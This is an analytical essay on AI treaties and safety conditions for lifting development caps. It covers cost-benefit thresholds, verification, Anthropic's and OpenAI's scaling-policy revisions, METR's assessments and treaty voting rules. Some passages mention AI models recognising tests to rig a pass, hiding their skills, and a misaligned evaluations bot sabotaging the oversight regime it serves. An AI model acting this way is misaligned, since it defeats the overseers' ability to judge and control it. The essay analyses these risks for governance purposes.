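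A cost-benefit calculation supports this. Let p be the chance that the model is safe, B the benefit of a step if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. The step is worth taking if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means L/B must be less than p/(1 − p). The loss can therefore be up to 19 times the benefit at 95% confidence, but only about 2.8 times at 74%. A research trial on an isolated cluster might meet the lower limit, while a public release whose possible loss was ten times its benefit would meet only the higher one.

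This answers much of the argument when the harm is limited and people can undo the step. A partial permission is narrower than a full approval, so it is an alternative to both a cap and blind trust. But it works only if its limits hold. The other parties would have to know where every copy of Kestrel was, which Scher and Thiergart thought feasible if its weights never left one closely watched data centre. The condition would then depend heavily on security, which inspectors can examine more directly than alignment.

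The reply fails if a single mistake could be irreversible. If L includes human extinction, no realistic value of p makes the step worthwhile by this calculation, unless containment is good enough to rule out that outcome. Governments also disagree about L. A government that thinks a rogue model could do about as much damage as a bad cyberattack may allow a step that another considers reckless, even if both accept the 74% figure.

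### Inability at low levels of capability

The second premise does not apply when a developer can show that its model is too weak to do the harm, because foreign examiners can test this. In Kestrel's case, the examiners were satisfied on biological weapons, so at least part of the safety condition worked without anyone having to trust the developer.

This disproves the claim that no safety condition can work, but half of the conclusion still stands, because a condition that a model can meet only by being weak is a capability cap. It is a better cap than a compute threshold, because a test for the dangerous skill would let a large but harmless model through. Finke suggests that limits on specific capabilities, such as the ability to replicate without human help, might need no relaxation condition, since they would target the danger directly. However, Finke thinks nobody has defined levels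 of capability in a way that a determined developer could not get round.

Inability arguments also weaken as models improve, and Scher and Thiergart warned that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced system is not hiding its skills. These arguments can therefore show that less capable models are safe, but they are of very little use at the frontier, where Kestrel is already too good at AI research for this defence to apply.

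### Caps with a stated exit

Another reply is that a safety condition differs from an unconditional cap even though nobody can meet the condition today. The condition commits the parties in advance to a reason for lifting the limit, and researchers can work towards meeting it.

The reply is an objection to the conclusion, not to the premises. In the short run, Kestrel stays switched off either way. The long-run difference is smaller than it looks, because the parties can end even a treaty without an exit clause. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets them do so at any time if they all consent. If a safety condition also needs every party to agree that a developer has met it, a rival can block approval as easily as it could refuse to lift a cap, though it would have to give a different reason. Stating the exit in the treaty matters more if a smaller group can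 decide whether the condition is met, or if the test is specific enough that a refusal would look dishonest.

Specific tests have a drawback, though. Finke compares several relaxation conditions on how accurately they track the real risk and how easily the parties can verify that someone has met them, and expects the more accurate ones usually to be harder to verify.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability |
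|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High |
| A fixed date | Low | High |
| Progress in safety research and social preparedness | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgment. The last row seems generous on verifiability, since Finke also calls it an open problem to determine when preparedness is sufficient. But the pattern fits the collapse argument. The parties could easily agree that a date had passed, but that wouldn't show anything about safety. A condition about safety itself is more useful, but it is harder to settle whether it has been met. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to aim for the wording of a condition regardless of its purpose, so an exit would create that incentive as well as hope.

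Another reason to write an exit, even if nobody can use it yet, is that it may be needed soon. Carlsmith points out that unless a halt stays fully effective for a long time, the question of how to approve safe progress may quickly become urgent. Better algorithms make any hidden or exempt chips more useful, so a cap may begin to fail before researchers have solved alignment. Parties that had never discussed terms for further development would then have to work them out in a crisis.

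### Better verification

The second premise is limited by the word "currently", and verification is likely to improve. Better verification would help most against cheating by developers and governments. Suppose that, of the 30% chance of a rigged pass, 20 percentage points come from developers who tamper with the test and 10 from models that recognise it. Perfect hardware and inspections would eliminate the tampering. The share of unsafe models that pass would then fall to 14.5%, and the chance that Kestrel is safe would rise from 74% to about 87%.

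That is a large gain, and it would also weaken the third premise, because rivals would no longer need to trust each other's account of how the test was done. It would still fall short of a 90% requirement. The remaining doubt is about the model, and only progress in alignment or evaluation could reduce it. The forecasts in this literature are mostly about tampering. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in their checks on large-scale AI if research on the open problems makes significant progress. They make no similar forecast about tests of whether a model is safe.

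Some parts of verification may get worse in the meantime. Baker and colleagues think it probably isn't viable to indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of compute or capability, because chips are becoming faster and more numerous and algorithms more efficient. They see verification as a way to oversee the frontier while societies prepare their defences. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is about this link between growing compute and verifying restraint.

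AI might also help with the checking. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two governments could jointly build an "evaluations bot" that would examine a model's weights and run experiments on it without revealing the model's secrets to either side. It could do work that neither government would trust the other's inspectors to do. But both would first have to be satisfied that the bot was competent and would not help the model it was examining, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned system might sabotage the regime it was meant to protect. A fairly simple bot might pass because it was incapable of causing such harm, but one capable enough to judge a frontier model would need its own safety case.

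## How safety conditions set by AI companies have fared

No treaty has yet applied a safety condition to AI development, but AI companies have written such conditions for themselves since 2023. Their policies are the closest there is to a real trial of the rule that development may proceed only if it is safe. Each company sets its own threshold, produces and judges the safety evidence, and can rewrite the rule. Most of the evidence on how these policies have fared comes from Anthropic, which has kept a public log of changes to its policy.

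### The original promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level matched a set of dangerous capabilities with the protections a model needed against misuse and theft. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

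OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models low, medium, high or critical on four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rules applied to a model's grade with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model graded medium or below. If a model was graded high, OpenAI could keep developing it and improve its safeguards but could not release it. OpenAI had to stop work on a model graded critical.

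Both policies were safety conditions, not capability caps, because a dangerous model could go ahead once its protections were good enough.

Anthropic soon found its own rules hard to follow exactly. Its change log (Anthropic, 2026) lists four ways it fell short of the first version of its safety policy. It finished a round of tests three days late, replaced a test of autonomy without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and did not design its tests in one field to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal in every case, and the three-day delay probably did no harm. But for three of the four lapses, the remedy included changing the policy. For example, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A country that missed a treaty deadline could not extend it on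 its own.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. A model with "high" capability now needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability needed them during development as well. OpenAI also removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, and said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to ensure that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

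The argument for such a clause is that a company achieves little by withholding a model if the public can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. This is fairly convincing for misuse, since a terrorist needs only one helpful model, but weaker for loss of control, because a second model that might escape adds another chance of disaster.

Anthropic revised its policy more often. The table shows the changes to its conditions, with the reasons from its log and announcements.

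| Version | Before | After | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI research thresholds not clearly separated | One for automating entry-level research, another for "dramatic acceleration" | To clarify when models need more than ASL-3 protection |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | Described as a minor revision |
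| 3.0, February 2026 | No training or deployment without the required safeguards | Company goals, risk reports and recommendations to the industry | One company cannot do it all alone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The same doubling, but explicitly of progress in capabilities, not of researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
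| 3.2, April 2026 | Company selects outside reviewers | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them and can request reviews | None in the log |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Earlier threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Revised threshold | To track the threat more closely |

The May 2025 change was a small edit, but Anthropic made it in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. That release is the best example of a company's condition working, because Anthropic tightened its safeguards before anyone had proved the model dangerous. However, it had just narrowed the range of thieves those safeguards had to stop. Recruiting an employee is one of the likelier ways for a rival government to obtain a model, so states negotiating a treaty would probably not regard the exclusion of such employees as minor.

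The largest change to Anthropic's policy began when a test stopped giving clear results. Until February 2026, the policy required a safety case covering the risks from misaligned goals once a model could automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

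Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole structure. The new version separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what Anthropic plans to do by itself. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because tests often left it unclear whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. PC Gamer summarised the argument as being that a pause is largely pointless when every other company is moving ahead quickly.

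A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 covers rivals in an appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", and makes the exception close to a general rule. Anthropic would still delay development, but only if it believed that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In a close race, each company could honestly believe that it had no real lead, and then none would stop.

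Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarified that "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" even where the policy does not require it. The policy once required Anthropic to pause, but now leaves it free to do so, as any company without a policy already is.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in the critical review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had replaced hard commitments with "reasonable-to-us arguments", but thought that breaking the promise openly was more honest than breaking it quietly later. It is hard to establish whether Anthropic dropped the condition because it was about to take effect. The timing might suggest so, but the employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year. Either way, the old condition was never tested in the case it was written for, in which a model passes a threshold before its safeguards are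 ready and the company stops.

Because Kestrel was skilled at AI research, version 2.2 would have required its developer to put the matching safeguards in place before going further. Under version 3.0, the developer would instead describe the danger in a risk report and decide for itself whether to continue.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A policy based on risk reports is only as good as the reports. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, began reviewing Anthropic's in 2025. Anthropic gave the evaluator both redacted and unredacted versions of the report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR considered this a clear advance in outside scrutiny but warned that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

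METR was more critical of Anthropic's next report, from February. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey on how people used its models, but METR thought the sample, questions and framing made it poor evidence about risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

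METR then investigated that possibility. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026, and worked the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. On 5 November they published the estimate cited earlier, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

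The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

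The acceleration is much harder to see from outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone with data only on released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Claude Mythos appeared. That argument fails once the internal models are included. A rival government relying on public information would therefore have missed much of the evidence.

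METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

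### The August report and the factor of two

The pace matters because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate at which capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic has to compare the current pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

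A doubling of progress is a much higher threshold than a doubling of researchers' productivity, which was one way to read version 3.0. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress in capabilities comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, and faster research directly improves only the algorithms. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment.

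Suppose compute and algorithms each used to supply half of the progress. If compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much labour. If researchers' productivity doubled, algorithms would improve about 1.41 times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by only about 21%.

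Cotra estimates that AI had to multiply labour by four to nine for progress to double, and that the figure is now perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12. Anthropic said its clarification in version 3.1 did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the reading it ruled out would have set a much lower threshold.

In the section on automated research in its public *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".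 METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's best guess but left out that the guess was only 0.03 from the threshold. The confidence interval for a similar measurement runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could have said with confidence which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Readers of the public version had no way to know that.

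In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, writing after the full assessment came out, thought the threshold had now been crossed.

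### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's own statements changed quickly that autumn in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two papers on 5 November. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

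The next day, Anthropic said in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner), not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the first was about a single model and the second was about where the company's research is heading.

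The policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expectations makes sense because benchmarks measure existing models, so a company that waited for benchmark results would apply its safeguards too late. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than an observation. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it redacted forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment. Zinner found no announcement of the decision on the company's news or policy pages.

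Anthropic also had more than one reason to make the statement. It was offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in all. American securities law makes a company liable for false or misleading statements to investors, which gives it a reason to be candid about risks. But rapid progress also makes a technology company more attractive to investors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. A company that understates its pace of progress to the public in August could, in principle, overstate it to investors in November. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that Anthropic did so. The filing's cover notes that no regulator had ruled on its accuracy or adequacy.

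Meeting the threshold does not stop development. Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic assessments of alignment, and better attacks on its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by October the company had finished a version of the last of these, an automated system for attacking its biological weapons safeguards, and had compared the results with those of outside bounty hunters. These precautions are useful, and an inspector could check some of them. But the stricter measures are in the recommendations to industry, of which Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

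### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as the first step in a wider plan to slow AI progress (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the arrangement a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

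Placing evaluators inside AI companies, with access to training, would close some of the gaps in METR's earlier work. An evaluator who works at the company every day may notice what a finished report leaves out, instead of having to trust the company's choice of evidence. Access to training would also help with models that behave well only when they recognise a test.

Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed that legislation require them across the industry. The White House accord of September recommended similar steps. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that working with embedded evaluators is the only part of the plan Anthropic will carry out alone.

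Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and work for a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss. An evaluator invited by a company can ask for information but cannot compel the company to provide it, and the company can withdraw the invitation. In METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic also decided which non-public facts METR could publish.

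METR's financial and working ties to AI companies also raise doubts about its independence. METR took no payment for the assessment, but it used free tokens (the units companies use to measure model usage) from Anthropic. It has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and says these companies have provided access and tokens for its research. An evaluator that depends on access has a reason to avoid offending the companies that grant it. When Anthropic chooses reviewers for its risk reports, approval by the Long-Term Benefit Trust gives some protection, although the trust is itself part of Anthropic's governance.

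METR's record is the best answer to these doubts. It published two reviews that criticised Anthropic's reports, and it told readers that most of the best evidence was missing. This is good evidence of METR's candour, but it does not help readers check whether METR was right. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full assessment, which would at least let an American public body see it.

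### From companies to states

Anthropic's public account became franker as more people gained the means to contradict it. This supports the proposal, in Baker and colleagues' verification scheme, that states make declarations which inspectors can check against private records. In August the public and private reports differed in emphasis, and only someone who had read both could see this. A treaty that accepted self-reports without such checks would encourage governments to slant them in the same way, even if they never lied outright.

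The companies' experience is much weaker evidence of whether states would keep a promise to stop. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally largely because its rivals had made no such commitment, and a treaty would aim to bind all competitors. The retreat shows that unilateral conditions are hard to maintain under competition, which is as much an argument for an international agreement as against one.

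In other respects, states would be harder to hold to their word than companies. Anthropic opened its records to a friendly American nonprofit but still withheld most of the strongest evidence to avoid helping competitors. A government would have a stronger reason to withhold the same evidence from a military rival. Courts, securities regulators and legislatures can also demand documents from companies, but no comparable authority can force a great power to open its laboratories. However, a state that wanted to escape a treaty's condition would have to withdraw, break the treaty, or persuade the other parties to amend it, whereas both companies changed their conditions by publishing new versions.

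## Who decides that the condition has been met, and by what rule

A state that believes its developer has met a treaty's safety condition must still get other states to agree. Whether it succeeds depends on whose consent it needs and on what happens to the limit if that consent is never given. Drafters have written much less about these rules than about thresholds. Finke (2026) gives the fullest treatment, asking how an agreement to limit frontier AI should end.

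Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped training compute, while a few countries outside the agreement keep some ability to build frontier models. The parties cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly because breaking the agreement would damage their reputations. They raise the cap in steps as they meet relaxation conditions. Meeting a termination condition would end the agreement altogether.

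### How existing treaties end

Finke looked for termination conditions in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been achieved. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave before then. Several let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of its country, and the party itself decides whether they have. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had such a clause. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise that withdrawal.

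Some treaties also have an expiry date. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two countries agreed to the extension only days before the treaty would have lapsed. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired. With a fixed date, everyone can tell when the limits end, but they end even if the danger remains.

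Article X of the NPT provided for a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for further fixed periods (*Text of the Treaty*, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). Ending the treaty was not an option. In 1995 the parties made it indefinite without a vote, according to the fact sheet *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011).

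The ban on mining in Antarctica, which Finke did not survey, is closer to a safety condition. The *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991) keeps the ban in place until a binding legal regime is in force that includes "an agreed means for determining whether" any mining would be acceptable, and on what terms. States must therefore agree on how to judge mines before anyone may open one. Because the clause lifts only the mining ban and leaves the rest of the protocol in force, it is a relaxation condition rather than a termination condition.

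### Four criteria and seven kinds of condition

Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria. The first two are accuracy and verifiability, which the earlier comparison used. An accurate condition has to hold up against both opponents who want to keep the limit and companies that want it gone. The third criterion is sovereignty, or how much freedom a state keeps to act on its own changing view of AI. The fourth is precedent, meaning whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

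| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
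| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them the work of malicious actors, so a treaty could set a target number. But the grade for incidents looks generous, because anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately, and a year with few incidents under a cap is weak evidence about the more capable models that would follow its removal. Under the condition about a global project, if the treaty names a state that must join, that state can keep the limit in force by staying out.

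Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect large economic gains from AI. Fear makes them more willing to accept intrusions and untried methods, and the expected gains make them want a limit that lifts when development is safe.

A rough score shows that the ranking depends on those assumptions. It counts High as 3, Medium as 2 and Low as 1, and weights the criteria from 4 down to 1 in Finke's order. With those weights, progress in preparedness scores 23, the absence of incidents 21 and a fixed date 19. If all four criteria count equally, the fixed date comes first with 9 and nothing else scores more than 8. Governments that are less worried than Finke assumes would probably choose a date.

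### Five years, then a condition

Nobody can yet write an accurate condition about preparedness, so Finke recommends writing it later. The cap would apply from the start, and the agreement would last five years. During that time, the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society, and they would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

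Finke takes the idea of a second stage from the treaties on the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments committed to research because they were not yet sure what to restrict, and binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that order, and so puts the limits before the conditions for relaxing them.

A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the parties would want to be free of the cap by the time the outsider could use its chips. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in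 a study of 86 international agreements.

Scher and colleagues are worried about the state that leaves, so their draft treaty requires 12 months' notice and makes a departing state hand over or disable its large chip clusters first. Finke is worried about a state that never joined, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. If Kestrel's home country gave notice under Finke's clause and started the 90-day run on the day its withdrawal took effect, the other parties would have about seven months' warning of the finished model. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the country would no longer have the chips for the run.

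Finke's recommendation is weakest when the parties disagree in the fifth year. The agreement ends unless they extend it, so a government that has lost interest in the cap can reject every condition the organisation proposes and then decline the extension, without showing that anything is safe. Finke suggests that the treaty could let a chosen subset of the parties approve the next phase if unanimity looks too unlikely. That would take this power away from any government outside the subset.

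### How sure a government has to be

Any government with a vote has to decide how much evidence is enough. The comparison of benefits and losses used earlier for partial permissions gives an exact answer. Approval is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)L, where p is the probability that the model is safe, B the benefit if it is and L the loss if it isn't, and a refusal counts as zero. Adding pL to both sides gives p(B + L) > L, and therefore

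p > L/(L + B).

If the possible loss is ten times the benefit, the government should approve if the probability of safety is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, the probability must be above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

In the earlier example, a test that nobody could rig left Kestrel 95% likely to be safe. A government that puts the loss at ten times the benefit would approve on that evidence, and one that puts it at 1,000 times would refuse. They disagree only about the size of the loss, so discussing the test further would not help them agree.

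Governments can also disagree because they would benefit unequally. Suppose an unsafe Kestrel would do 500 units of harm to both its home country and a neighbour, while a safe one would bring the home country 100 units of benefit and the neighbour 5. To approve it, the home country needs the probability that Kestrel is safe to be above 500/600, or 83%, and the neighbour needs it to be above 500/505, or 99%. At 95%, the home country would vote for approval and the neighbour against. If they split the benefits equally, each would receive 52.5 units and need a probability above 500/552.5, or about 90%, so both would approve. Promises to share AI's benefits are usually meant to attract members, but here they also bring members' standards closer together. They would do little to change the standard of a government that believes L includes human extinction.

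Refusing a model can also lead to harm if an outsider then builds a similar one with less care. If the expected harm from refusing is C, approval is worthwhile when p > (L − C)/(L + B). With L at ten times B and C at twice B, the required p falls from 91% to 73%. The parties to an agreement that leaves capable countries outside will therefore tend to approve models on weaker evidence.

The option to delay, by contrast, raises the required probability of safety, because a refusal often only postpones the benefit while the developer gathers more evidence. Suppose waiting a year would settle whether Kestrel was safe but lose a tenth of the benefit. Approving today would then gain only 0.1B over waiting. With the loss still at 10B, the required probability that Kestrel is safe rises to 10/10.1, or 99%. A developer that is likely to have better evidence next year therefore has a weaker case for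 approval now.

### Voting rules and what happens without agreement

Suppose five governments accept the same estimate of the probability that Kestrel is safe. Their stakes differ, so they would approve it at probabilities above 80%, 91%, 95%, 99% and 99.9%. The table shows how high the estimate must be before the limit is lifted, depending on the voting rule and on the default, which is what happens if a vote fails.

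| Votes needed | Limit persists unless they vote to lift it | Limit lapses unless they vote to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 99.9% | 80% |
| Four of five | 99% | 91% |
| Three of five | 95% | 95% |

If a limit stays in force until governments agree to lift it, a unanimity rule lets the most cautious government keep it. If the limit lapses unless they agree to renew it, the same rule lets the most eager government end it. A qualified majority reduces the difference between these defaults, and a simple majority removes it. If the estimate is 96%, three governments want to lift the limit and two want to keep it. Under unanimity, the outcome would then depend on the default and not on the evidence. Negotiators who argue about the size of the majority but accept a default without discussion may be conceding the more important point.

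The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and its limit on training runs stays in place unless the Executive Council changes it by consensus. The Council would at first consist of only the United States and China, so either could block a change. The head of the technical body could authorise a larger run for an activity judged safe, but either country could veto that too. Two countries can agree more easily than a hundred, but the other members would have no vote on a risk they share.

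The two countries would also hold vetoes over smaller projects, because runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This makes a careless approval less likely but lets each country delay its rival's ordinary work. Although a veto over relaxing a limit protects that limit, a veto over enforcement weakens the agreement. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the council's consensus, so a council member could apparently block an inspection of its own data centre.

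Until 2048, lifting Antarctica's mining ban requires the agreement of all the consultative parties, the states that govern the continent, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. After that, any of them can call a review conference, which can adopt a change by a majority that includes three-quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. But the change takes effect only once three-quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all of the 1991 parties. The government or parliament of any 1991 party can therefore still block the change after the conference by refusing to ratify it.

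Under the text from the Centre for International Law, any party may give notice to leave the protocol if a change has not taken effect three years after its adoption. The withdrawal takes effect two years later, so one objector can hold the others to the ban for at most about five years. This right to withdraw probably makes governments more willing to sign, and it encourages the objector to bargain. Withdrawal would be riskier in an AI treaty, because a country that left after five years to train a dangerous model could harm everyone who stayed.

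### A scientific condition that members met and did not act on

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, in 1982 to set catch limits for commercial whaling to zero. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* says the decision was partly due to scientific uncertainty, and the decision's wording implied that better knowledge might later allow catches of some stocks. The commission's scientists then spent more than eight years on a method for setting safe catch limits. The IWC's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) records that the commission accepted their specification.

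The moratorium stayed in place because members had also agreed that whaling could not resume without an inspection and observation scheme, and they could not settle how many international observers the scheme needed, how to trace whale products or who would pay. In 2005 Japan proposed rules that would have ended the moratorium. The proposal needed a three-quarters majority but received 23 votes for and 29 against, with 5 abstentions. By 2006 the working group had reached an impasse and could not recommend further joint work.

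The proposal would have lost that vote under a simple majority too, so the three-quarters rule did not decide the outcome. The moratorium continued by default, because commercial whaling needed a new decision to restart and most members did not want one. The IWC lists "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" among the original reasons for the moratorium, and a safe catch limit does not address the objection of a government that opposes killing whales at all. The 1982 wording committed the IWC only to a review, though whaling nations might still call the outcome a broken promise. Countries that joined an AI halt because they feared unemployment could likewise oppose lifting it even after developers had demonstrated safety.

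### What an expert council could decide

Giving the decision to a council of experts is one way to keep such motives out of it. Finke considers asking the council to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement, and basing the decision on the result. Governments may be reluctant to accept this because the treaty would bind them to the council's view, even if they gave unemployment more weight than the experts do or were more or less cautious about the same risk.

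Finke alternatively proposes that the council judge only whether somebody has solved certain narrower problems, chosen in advance like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This would leave less room for the experts' own values, but governments would first have to agree that solving those problems was enough. Finke does not think any of the candidate problems would be sufficient alone.

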